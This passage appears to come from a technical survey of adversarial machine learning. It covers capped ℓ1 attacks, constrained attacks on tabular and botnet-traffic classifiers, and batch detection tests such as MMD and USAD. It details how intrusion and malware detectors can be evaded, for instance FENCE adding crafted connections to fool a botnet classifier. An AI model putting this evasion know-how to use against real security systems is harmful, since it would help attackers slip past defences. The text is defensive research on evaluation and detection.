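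On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 12, the suite gave lower robust accuracies than the original papers reported. For three models trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, accuracy fell from 53–55% to 46.5–51.9%. For two models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, it fell much further, from 59.6% to 7.6% and from 81.2% to 15.1%. The 15.1% figure comes from a copy that Croce and Hein retrained because they could not obtain the original.

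The projection explains only part of these drops. Five older attacks together brought the same two ℓ∞ models down to 6.9% and 15.1% robust accuracy, counting the model as defeated on an input if any of the five succeeded. Strong enough attacks already existed, but the original evaluations had relied on weaker ones. The exact projection improved SLIDE only slightly but improved ℓ1-APGD a lot. In practice, this meant that a single attack with little tuning could achieve most of the reduction in robust accuracy. With 100 steps, ℓ1-APGD left one ℓ2-trained model with 37.1% robust accuracy, while SLIDE left it with 48.8%.

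The choice of attack mattered even more in training. When Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE examples, it kept resisting SLIDE, but partway through training its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD suddenly fell to nearly zero. Training on ten-step ℓ1-APGD examples avoided this collapse and produced a network with 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 60.3% under ℓ1-AutoAttack. The five older attacks together reduced accuracy slightly further, to 59.7%, still 7.9 points above the next best model under the same attacks.

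Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's examples all change a similar number of values, so the network learns to resist only examples of that kind. When they made SLIDE change 5% of the values per step instead of 1%, the collapse disappeared, but robust accuracy was only about 50%. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they say they have no final explanation.

Researchers still use this budget. *S2O* (2026) evaluates ℓ1 robustness on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with a budget of 12, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains on APGD examples of the same size. But only the ℓ1 version of APGD uses the exact projection. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), standard APGD still relies on clipping afterwards.

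### Whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes

An ℓ1 attack tends to make a few large changes, so it is unclear whether it would still work if no value could change much. Large changes are often easy to see, and a defender may be able to remove them. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) suggests that clipping inside the network's layers might stop few-pixel attacks, because their changes are outliers.

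Early results were mixed on whether limiting the size of each change weakens attacks that change few pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) limited both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change, and its attacks succeeded against standard models only 50–70% of the time. Modas and colleagues limited only the size. Their SparseFool attack always succeeded on 100 ImageNet images, and raising the limit above about 25 levels out of 255 barely reduced the number of pixels it needed. An attacker who is allowed to change more pixels can make up for a limit on how much each one changes.

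Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this more widely. They kept the ℓ1 budget and the valid range and added a cap $c$ on the change to any single value, counting each colour channel of a pixel separately. The projection only needs to replace the room $r_i$ with the smaller of $r_i$ and $c$. In the three-pixel example, a cap of 0.2 gives (0.1, 0.2, −0.1). This shifts 0.05 of the change from the second pixel to the third and keeps the total size of the changes at 0.4.

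The study covered six standard models: a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10 for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer for ImageNet. The team ran three attacks on each model, for 18 settings in total. The attacks were ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, which searches for the smallest successful change. The budgets were 4 on the CIFAR sets and 20 on ImageNet. For each setting, the team tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and picked the tightest that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate.

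That cap was at most 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median size of the largest single change fell by about 80%. The changes also spread over more values, and their "effective support" nearly tripled. Shirian and colleagues calculate this as $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals $k$ when a change is spread evenly over $k$ values.

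The number of values in an image helps to explain why the caps hinder attacks so little. With a cap of 2/255, an attack can use up a budget of 4 by changing 510 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values. The attack therefore has plenty of values to spread its changes over, provided that the extra ones also influence the label.

Smaller total size does not explain why the capped changes were more spread out. When the uncapped attacks were rerun with the total size of each successful capped change as the budget, ℓ1-APGD's median largest change on ImageNet and ResNet-50 was 0.457, compared with 0.016 with the cap.

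The median of 97% adds little information because the selection rule guaranteed at least 95%. How tight the caps could be is more informative, but it depends on the rule. Raising the requirement from 95% to 99% increases the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255, and five of the 18 settings then need a cap of 64/255.

Retention is also relative to each attack's own uncapped success rate, which may be poor. On ViT-B/16, ℓ1-APGD succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap, 67.25% at the selected cap of 4/255 and 78.75% at 32/255. The official retention of 106% reflects a weak baseline, because every capped change is also allowed without the cap and a perfect uncapped attack would do at least as well. Relative to the 78.75% at the looser cap, retention is only 85%. SLIDE's comparison is also flawed because its uncapped runs used its original projection and its capped runs used the exact one. The baseline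 was sounder for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, where ℓ1-APGD and FMN came within three points of the full ℓ1-AutoAttack suite.

### Clipping to the cap afterwards

Shirian and colleagues also tried the shortcut of running an uncapped attack and cutting its changes down to the cap at the end. They used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that ResNet-18 classified correctly, with a cap of 16/255:

| Attack | Success, clipped afterwards | Success, optimised within the limits | Difference in points |
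|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% | 45.5 |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% | 88.1 |

Both methods had to satisfy the same final limits, so the difference comes entirely from how the attack searched. Clipping probably weakens FMN more because FMN looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Its results lie close to the decision boundary, so removing even a little of the change can restore the correct label.

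### Mixed results on adversarially trained models

The pattern was less regular for four adversarially trained models, which the team attacked with ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE. On Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network, ℓ1-APGD needed a cap of 32/255 and SLIDE needed 64/255. On a network trained against all three norms, both attacks needed 64/255. On the other two models, an ℓ∞-trained transformer for CIFAR-10 and another for ImageNet, no cap the team tried preserved 95% of ℓ1-APGD's success.

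One plausible reason is that ℓ∞ training makes a network resistant to small changes spread over the whole image. A cap forces an ℓ1 attack towards that kind of change by ruling out the large changes that the training did not cover. SLIDE's result on the ImageNet transformer seems to contradict this explanation, because the attack kept its full success at a cap of only 4/255. But this result is little evidence of what a stronger attack would need, since SLIDE's baseline success rate there was 6%, or about 44 of 731 images, compared with 20.8% for ℓ1-APGD.

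The uncapped attacks also succeeded on less than 13% of images for the ℓ1-trained and three-norm networks at the main budget of 4, so a change of a few percentage points in retention for these networks corresponds to a small number of images. The results rule out a single cap that suits every model, but they do not explain why the models differ.

### Interpreting a low success rate after clipping

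A low success rate after clipping does not show that the model is robust within the allowed set, because valid images other than the clipped ones may still fool it. For FMN on ResNet-18, an evaluator who relied on clipping would have reported a robust accuracy of about 96%, but optimising within the same limits shows that the true figure is at most about 8%.

In other cases, part of the drop reflects a real difficulty for the attacker. SparseFool restored the success rate on VGG-16 from 13% to 100% by changing one value at a time and going on to the next when a value reached its limit. But it changed a median of 0.18% of the pixels, about five times the share the invalid attack had needed. If an attacker can alter only 19 pixels, the valid range may offer some protection. The amount of protection is uncertain because SparseFool does not find the smallest possible number of pixels. On CIFAR-10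 and a VGG-19 network, it changed about 11 pixels per image, while a much slower search needed only one or two in a test on 100 images.

The clipped rate is the right measure if the attacker cannot recompute the change, for instance because they prepared it for another model and the target system clips its inputs. An attacker with access to the target model can recompute it.

Evaluators can detect the problem by measuring how much of the budget the attack still uses after clipping. In the three-pixel example it used only 0.15 out of 0.4, so it did not test the full budget. Evaluators can fix this by rerunning the attack with the exact projection and several random starts. Even then, a low success rate is not conclusive, because some defences make gradients uninformative. On one such model in Croce and Hein's tests, ten runs of ℓ1-APGD left a robust accuracy of 27.2%. A black-box attack that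 used no gradients reduced it to 20.2%, and the full suite of attacks reduced it to 16.9%.

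## Rules that link one feature to another

Keeping each value in range is enough for an image, because a file can store any combination of pixel values. Tables, network traffic and program files also have rules about how one value relates to another. Suppose a monitoring system records that a computer sent 1,000 bytes over 10 connections, an average of 100 bytes per connection. An attack changes these values to 1,020, 10.3 and 97. All three are in range, but no traffic could produce this record, because the number of connections must be whole and 1,020 divided by 10.3 is about 99, not 97. Rounding 10.3 to 10 doesn't make the record valid, because the average would then have to be 102. A record with 1,020 bytes, 12 connections and 85 bytes per connection obeys both rules.

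### Kinds of rules

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, define a small language for domain constraints. A rule compares two arithmetic expressions or restricts a feature to a list of values, and "and" and "or" join short rules into longer ones. An expression can also refer to a feature's original value, so the language can state that a feature must not change or may only increase. With $x_i$ for the original value and $x'_i$ for the altered one, the main kinds of rule are:

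| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The attacker cannot control a connection's round-trip time | $x'_i = x_i$ |
| Data type | The number of connections is a whole number | $x'_i \in \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}$ |
| One-way change | The attacker can add traffic but not remove it | $x'_i \ge x_i$ |
| Linear relation | A web address is at least as long as the hostname in it | $x'_i \ge x'_j$ |
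| Non-linear relation | The average is the total divided by the count | $x'_i = x'_j / x'_k$ |

Categories are a common source of errors. A table usually stores a connection's protocol in several columns, with a 1 for the protocol in use and a 0 in the others. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can set the TCP column to 0.5, a value no real connection can have.

Non-linear relations can be fairly complicated. In a set of loan records from Lending Club, a US lender, the monthly instalment $I$ depends on the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

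$$I = L \cdot \frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14 dollars. If an attack cuts the loan to 9,000 dollars and leaves the rate and term unchanged, the instalment must fall to 298.93 dollars. Simonetto and colleagues found 10 relations between features in the loan data, 7 of them non-linear. In CTU-13, a set of botnet and ordinary traffic recorded at a Czech university, they found 360, 34 of them non-linear.

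### Writing rules and learning them

Some rules follow from definitions, such as the formula for an average. Others come from a protocol standard or from what the attacker controls, and Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that writing them down usually takes a domain expert. Learning the rules from data saves this work, but the learned rules can forbid possible inputs or allow impossible ones.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) uses Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every rule of a given form and deletes each one that any recorded example breaks. In the paper's illustration, the remote-login service SSH runs only over the TCP protocol, the clock service NTP runs only over UDP, and DNS, which looks up internet addresses, runs over either. Given records of all four legitimate combinations, the algorithm learns to reject SSH over UDP and NTP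 over TCP. But if the data contained no DNS over TCP, the algorithm would keep a rule against that combination, even though it is possible.

The algorithm makes the opposite error when its starting rules are too simple. In the experiments, each part of a rule could specify only one value of a feature, as in "the protocol is UDP or the service is SSH". The team chose this form because it leaves the attacker the most freedom. But in the four-combination example, the legitimate records break every rule of this form, so the algorithm would delete all the rules and accept SSH over UDP.

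The team learned rules from training records and applied them to test records to measure how often the rules reject genuine inputs. The rules rejected 1.7% of the test records in NSL-KDD, an old but widely used intrusion-detection set, and 0.45% in a set of phishing and legitimate websites. These rates are low, but they could rise as real traffic changes. A false rule makes a model look safer than it is, because the evaluator throws out attacks that would have worked. The team could not measure how often the rules accept impossible records, because the data contain none.

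### Updating linked features together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, group linked features into families and change each family as a unit. Their attack repeats these steps until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants:

1. Compute the gradient for every feature the attacker can change, and pick the feature with the largest one.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, change the family's representative feature and recompute the others from the rules. If it doesn't, change it alone.
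3. If a change to a family takes the record outside the perturbation budget, halve the change and try again.

Such an attack might start from 1,000 bytes and 10 connections, add 20 bytes and two connections, and would then calculate the average as 85 bytes per connection.

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on a neural network that used CTU-13 data to find computers infected with the Neris botnet. The network received 756 features that summarised traffic on 17 ports, numbered channels that separate services such as web and login traffic. The attacker could change 432 of these features by adding traffic. The features for each port formed a family, with the number of packets sent as its representative. At an ℓ2 distance of 16, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. In one case it needed only 12 extra connections, each with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, on port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic.

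The method requires someone to define the families and update rules for each new application. Chernikova and Oprea also took the minimum and maximum of each continuous feature from the training data, so valid values may fall outside these limits.

### Genetic search with a penalty for violations

MoEvA2, the main attack of Simonetto and colleagues, needs only a list of rules. It turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of any violation. For a rule $a = b$ the penalty is $|a - b|$, and for $a \le b$ it is $\max(0, a - b)$. The record with 1,020 bytes, 10.3 connections and an average of 97 has a penalty of about 2.03 for the average and 0.3 for the fractional connection, or about 2.33 in total. The record with 12 connections and an average of 85 has a penalty of zero. In practice the attack first rescales every feature to between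 0 and 1.

The search begins with many copies of the original record, which obeys all the rules. In each generation it combines pairs of candidates and changes some values at random. It then scores every candidate on the model's probability for the malicious class, the distance from the original and the total penalty. It favours a candidate if no other is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The search uses the model's probabilities but not its gradients, so it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees.

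The team compared MoEvA2 with three gradient attacks on neural networks. One was ordinary PGD. Another ran PGD and then used a mathematical solver to look for a nearby record that obeyed the rules. The last was C-PGD, which subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to raise. The table gives the percentage of original records for which each attack met the rules and the budget, fooled the model, or did both at once:

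| Data | Attack | Rules and budget met | Model fooled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | PGD, then solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the traffic data, PGD fooled the model every time, but never with a possible record. The solver repaired every record, but the model then classified them all correctly. Clipping had the same effect on ℓ1 attacks, because a repair made without taking the model into account can undo the change that fooled it. C-PGD takes the rules into account during the search, but Simonetto and colleagues think the 360 rules in CTU-13 pulled its gradient in too many directions.

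MoEvA2 did much worse against random forests, succeeding on 5.41% to 41.51% of records across four data sets. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the rules.

The same team tried adding artificial rules as a defence. For pairs of important features, they created a new feature that records whether exactly one of the two values is at or above its average, and required it to stay correct. MoEvA2's success rate against the neural networks fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan data and from 100% to 0% on CTU-13. These figures may overstate the protection, because an attacker could recompute the new feature after each change, as FENCE recomputes an average. Some of the protection could still be real, since the model also uses the new features to classify.

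### Gradient attacks that repair each step

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected that C-PGD failed because it searched badly. Their replacement, CAPGD, halves its step size when progress stalls and carries over part of each previous step. It runs from both the original record and a random starting point. After every step, a repair operation recomputes any feature that a rule defines exactly, such as an average or a loan instalment.

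On the loan data, CAPGD cut one neural network's robust accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, while C-PGD had not lowered it. On CTU-13, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks. The full constrained adaptive attack, CAA, therefore runs CAPGD first and passes the records on which it fails to the slower genetic search. CAA gave or tied for the lowest robust accuracy in 19 of 20 combinations of data set and network, and ran up to five times faster than the genetic search alone.

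The CTU-13 results also show that a short search can make a model look robust. At the standard settings, CAA left one network with 94.0% robust accuracy and another with 40.8%. With ten times as many search steps, both accuracies fell to zero, though two other networks still withstood the attack. An impossible record counts as a failed attack, so these accuracies depend on both the model and the attack's ability to satisfy the rules.

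### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues reported misclassification rates above 95% on network data under domain constraints, and concluded that these constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of PGD examples violated the constraints and that enforcing them raised model accuracy by up to 34%, and concluded that constraints do add robustness.

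The main figures measure different things. The 95% is the success rate of an attack built to obey the rules, while the 82% is how often an attack that ignores the rules breaks them. Both could be true of the same model. The experiments also differed in almost every other respect:

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | NSL-KDD with 41 features and UNSW-NB15 with 48 | NSL-KDD cut to 11 features and phishing data with 10 |
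| Rules | Which features can occur with each protocol | 5,330 learned rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for phishing |
| Main attack | Changes the most influential features and checks the rules as it goes | PGD, then a repair of up to 20% of the features |
| Additional limit | None in the main test | Each value stays in the range seen for the record's true class |

The 2020 study placed only loose limits on its attack. The attack could combine a protocol with a feature if even one training record did, and no rule tied an average to a total. If the attack changed the service from one that uses UDP to one that uses TCP, it also switched the protocol and set every feature that didn't belong with TCP to zero. In one NSL-KDD run, it changed about four features per record. It nearly always set the service to the chat system IRC and raised a count of file accesses, because both were strongly associated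 with harmless traffic in the data.

In the 2021 study, PGD could change every feature at once, but the repair could change only about two of the 10 or 11. The repair failed on about 40% of the PGD examples for the phishing data, where the 34% gain occurred, and the team counted each failure as a correct classification. Part of the gain therefore reflects the limits of this repair method, and a better attack might have found valid examples that fooled the model.

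The 2021 team also tried an attack that changes one feature at a time, and the results support this explanation. After 10 steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the repair worked almost every time. The attack's design probably explains much of the disagreement, but neither study varied the data, rules and attack separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

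### Constrained attacks in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly refined these methods. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that gradually adjusts altered loan records to fit the rules better. Its adversarial examples reportedly fooled the network as often as those of C-PGD and CAPGD and came much closer to satisfying six relations between features. But a record that almost obeys a rule still breaks it, as the expense totals that were wrong by a penny did.

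*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA, an attack that learns relations between features from the data, changes each feature according to its type, and then uses a logic solver to make the result satisfy those relations. This avoids writing the relations by hand, but the learned ones may be wrong. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a black-box attack for tables that mix numbers and categories. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the constrained adaptive attack to test models pretrained to handle many different tables.

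Records generated to resemble the training data can still break the rules, so they still need checking. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* cites a study in which up to 99% of the samples from generative models broke feasibility constraints.

Evaluators also disagree about how to count impossible records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that gives these records less weight instead of treating them as failed attacks. A record keeps its full weight up to a threshold distance from the original. The weight falls to a tenth at twice that distance and keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Invalid categories add to the distance but, according to the published description, only when the record is already past the threshold. An invalid record close to the original could therefore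 count in full. AURORA's constrained attacks also round whole-number features and choose a single category, which would turn 10.3 connections into 10 but leave the average wrong.

### From a valid record to a working object

Even a record that obeys every listed rule may not correspond to anything real. Dyrmishi and colleagues' definition guarantees a real counterpart only if the rules exactly capture all the constraints of the domain. For example, an attacker who can only add to the original 1,000 bytes and 10 connections cannot produce the record with 1,020 bytes and 12 connections if the protocol needs at least 40 bytes to open a connection, because the two new connections would share just 20 bytes. An attacker who can also shorten the original 10 connections might be able to produce it.

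Files have the same problem. Under one rule in the malware data of Simonetto and colleagues, the imports marked as present (functions a program borrows from elsewhere) cannot outnumber the program's total imports. An attack can satisfy this rule by marking one more import and raising the total by one, but that doesn't produce a program that runs. Editing the real program may also change features the attack left alone, as Pierazzi and colleagues found with Android apps.

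The object must also still do what the attacker wants. Switching a record from UDP to TCP may satisfy every protocol rule but describe traffic that no longer carries out the attack. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues argued that replaying old attacks on modern equipment would not settle this, so they froze random sets of features instead. With only five features free to change, the adversarial attack still succeeded slightly less than half the time on 317 records that the model had classified correctly and with high confidence. An attack can evidently succeed under many restrictions, but a real attacker may not be able to change five random features safely. The 2021 study kept each value within the range seen for its class, but values that are typical individually may still not work in combination.

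FENCE goes further by converting its altered features back into connection logs. Chernikova and Oprea assume that the attacker controls the outside server, which sends no reply. An ordinary TCP connection needs a reply before it carries data, so the attacker would need software that sends packets without waiting for one. The CTU-13 logs do contain a similar one-sided connection, so such traffic may be possible. To confirm the attack, someone would have to send the packets, record them with the same monitoring system, and check that the classifier accepts the traffic and the botnet still works.

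## Testing whether a batch of inputs differs from clean data

An attack can obey every rule of its domain and still leave a pattern across many inputs. For example, a dozen identical connections, each with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, may look unusual even if one alone may look ordinary. A two-sample test can detect such patterns by comparing a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones. *USAD* suggests running such a test on a queue of incoming queries, so that an alarm can trigger slower checks or human inspection.

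### How the test works

The null hypothesis is that the batch and the clean data come from the same distribution. The test measures the difference between them with a single number, the test statistic, and the defender has to decide how large a value is suspicious.

A permutation test pools the clean and suspect sets, then repeatedly splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, typically hundreds or thousands of times. Under the null hypothesis the labels "clean" and "suspect" are interchangeable, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) explains, so the real split should look like any other. The p-value is the share of splits, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the real split's.

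The defender raises the alarm when the p-value is at or below a level chosen in advance, often 5%. This level caps the false-alarm rate, the share of clean batches that set off the alarm. The test's power, the share of adversarial batches that set off the alarm, depends on the attack, the batch size and the statistic. Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be a burden, since a system that tests 1,000 clean batches a day could raise about 50 false alarms.

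### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how far apart two distributions are from the similarity between pairs of inputs. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the kernel width $\sigma$. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent clean inputs and $y$ and $y'$ independent suspect ones, then

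$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

This is large when inputs resemble others in their own set more than inputs in the other set. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For $n$ clean and $m$ suspect inputs, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard unbiased estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

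The estimate leaves out comparisons of an input with itself, which makes it correct on average but allows it to be negative.

Take the clean values 0 and 1, the suspect values 2 and 3, and a kernel width of 1. The similarity is 0.607 for values one apart, 0.135 for two apart and 0.011 for three apart. The estimate is therefore

$$0.607 + 0.607 - \tfrac{2}{4}(0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135) \approx 0.77$$

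The four values can form two pairs in only three ways:

| Split | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3}, the real one | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The real split has the largest value, but the p-value is still 1/3 because there are only three possible splits. Suspect values of 1,000 and 1,001 would give the same p-value. With three inputs in each set there are ten splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With four in each there are 35, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. Two sets of equal size therefore need at least four inputs each to reach the 5% level, even if they don't overlap, and real batches need many more because they do overlap.

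The kernel width also matters, because a very small width makes every input look unlike every other and a very large one makes them all look alike. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the common rule of basing the width on the median distance between the pooled inputs. It compares 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 altered ones, using 1,000 permutations. Where the permutations take too long, *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers a version of the test that runs hundreds of times faster but has less power.

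### How many examples the first tests needed

Grosse and colleagues applied MMD with a Gaussian kernel directly to the models' inputs. They used MNIST, the DREBIN malware data reduced to 955 features, and MicroRNA, a medical dataset of 3,966 blood-serum samples with five measurements each. They tested four attacks. Two were the gradient-sign attack and JSMA, which repeatedly changes the feature that contributes most to the wrong label. The other two targeted linear support vector machines and decision trees.

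The team counted an attack as detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 trials. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as they should at the 5% level. These are the smallest batches that met the standard:

| Data | Gradient sign | JSMA | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | More than 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
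| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

Attacks that changed few pixels were the hardest to detect. The decision-tree attack changed about one pixel per digit, and the MMD between its images and ordinary digits was 0.100, slightly less than the 0.105 between two sets of ordinary digits. JSMA changed about 20 pixels and had an MMD of 0.14, while a gradient-sign attack with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.275 had an MMD of 0.603. But harmless changes such as mirroring the digits also raised the MMD, in that case to 0.306, so a high MMD is not in itself evidence of an attack.

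The DREBIN results for the gradient-sign and support-vector attacks mean little for security, because DREBIN's features are zeros and ones and these attacks produce fractions. A program that checks for fractions would catch each altered record without needing a batch of 10 or 50.

The finding that about 50 examples per class suffice comes from a second experiment, which compared adversarial inputs with clean inputs of a single class. In the published table, 50 examples were enough to detect every attack when the clean inputs came from the adversarial inputs' original class. When they came from the class the model had predicted, detecting JSMA on MNIST took 100 examples, and the test did not detect the decision-tree attack on MNIST or on DREBIN's malware. The paper's text says instead that the predicted class works better, so either the text or the table must be wrong. The difference matters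 because a defender sees only the predicted class. Fifty per class can also mean 500 inputs in total if an attack spreads evenly over ten classes.

A batch test doesn't reveal which inputs are adversarial. To identify them, Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to their models and retrained them on two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner later defeated this method. On MNIST, the retrained models assigned at least 99.7% of gradient-sign examples with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 or more to the new class, and 83.8% of JSMA examples. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. However, a model trained only on gradient-sign examples detected just 9.6% of JSMA examples and misclassified the rest.

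### Why raw pixels can hide an attack

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.275 is almost nine times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Perturbations of the smaller size barely change the MMD on raw pixels. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated images have an average squared distance of 384. Changing every value in one of them by 8/255 typically adds only about 3. If the kernel width equals the typical distance between images, their similarity drops from 0.607 to 0.604. A test would need a very large batch to distinguish such a small difference from the ordinary variation between photographs.

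Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, respond to earlier reports that MMD had failed to tell adversarial data from natural data. Their test, SAMMD, looks at the network's internal representation as well as the pixels. An attack that changes the label has to change what the last layers of the network compute, even if the image hardly changes. The kernel is

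$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y) + \epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels and $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. If two images have similar pixels but very different outputs at that layer, $s$ is close to zero and the overall similarity falls to about $\epsilon_0 q$, where $\epsilon_0$ is between 0 and 1.

SAMMD learns only three parameters, $\epsilon_0$ and the widths of the two kernels. It chooses them to maximise the test's estimated power on one part of the data, then runs the test on the rest. Tuning the kernel and testing it on the same images would produce too many false alarms, but splitting the data leaves fewer suspect inputs for the test.

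The third change is that SAMMD sets its threshold with a "wild bootstrap", which simulates the null hypothesis while allowing for dependence between inputs. An attacker might make 20 adversarial examples from one photograph, and an ordinary permutation test would count them as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A classifier two-sample test replaces the kernel with a model. The defender labels the reference inputs "clean" and the batch "suspect", trains a classifier to separate them on half of the data, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 100 held-out inputs split equally between the sets, about 59 correct answers would raise an alarm at the 5% level. Instead of counting correct answers, a variant compares the classifier's average raw scores on the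 two sets, which also reflect its confidence.

Gao and colleagues describe the classifier test as a special case of MMD. MMD compares the average values of many functions on the two sets and takes the largest difference, while the classifier test compares the averages of one learned function. Since the classifier can learn whatever sets the batches apart, the defender doesn't have to choose a kernel. But the test needs a lot of data. If half of a batch of ten suspect inputs is held out for testing, only five are left for training, and a flexible model can easily memorise those without learning anything that applies to the other five. According to *USAD*, SAMMD has significantly more power than this kind of test.

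### Newer tests that need smaller batches

Several recent methods use MMD differently. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tunes MMD for statistical power, then uses it to train a denoiser, a model that alters adversarial images so that they resemble clean ones and the classifier labels them correctly. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies MMD to batches of queries sent to a language model to detect attempts to copy the model. The detector averages kernels of four widths and sets its threshold by comparing pairs of clean batches, so it needs no examples of attacks.

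*USAD* argues that MMD is the wrong statistic for small batches, because it is most sensitive to a shift in the average position of the data and much less sensitive to a change in spread. It therefore measures the spread of each set as

$$V = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x)] - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]$$

For a Gaussian kernel the first term is 1, so $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. The statistic is the squared difference between the two sets' values of $V$. In the earlier example, {0, 1} and {2, 3} have the same spread, so this statistic is zero although the MMD is large. If the suspect values were −1 and 2, their average would match that of the clean values, and the squared MMD would be −0.12, but the spread statistic would be 0.35. A defender can evidently benefit from checking both statistics.

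USAD's second statistic measures how stable the network's representation of each image is when USAD adds random noise to the image 200 times. Adversarial images tend to lie near a decision boundary, so their representations should be less stable than those of clean images. Both statistics use the representation at the second-to-last layer, so the defender needs access to the model's internals.

On CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD with a budget of 4/255, the power of each test at the 5% level was:

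| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An adaptive version of PGD, designed to both fool the classifier and reduce USAD's statistic, lowered the test's power to 81.8% with 10 images per batch, but power was still 99.8% with 20. Another attack searched for the smallest possible change, and its changes had an average ℓ2 size of 0.072. USAD detected only 44.8% of this attack's batches, even with 50 images in each. The perfect scores in the table therefore apply to ordinary PGD at one budget.

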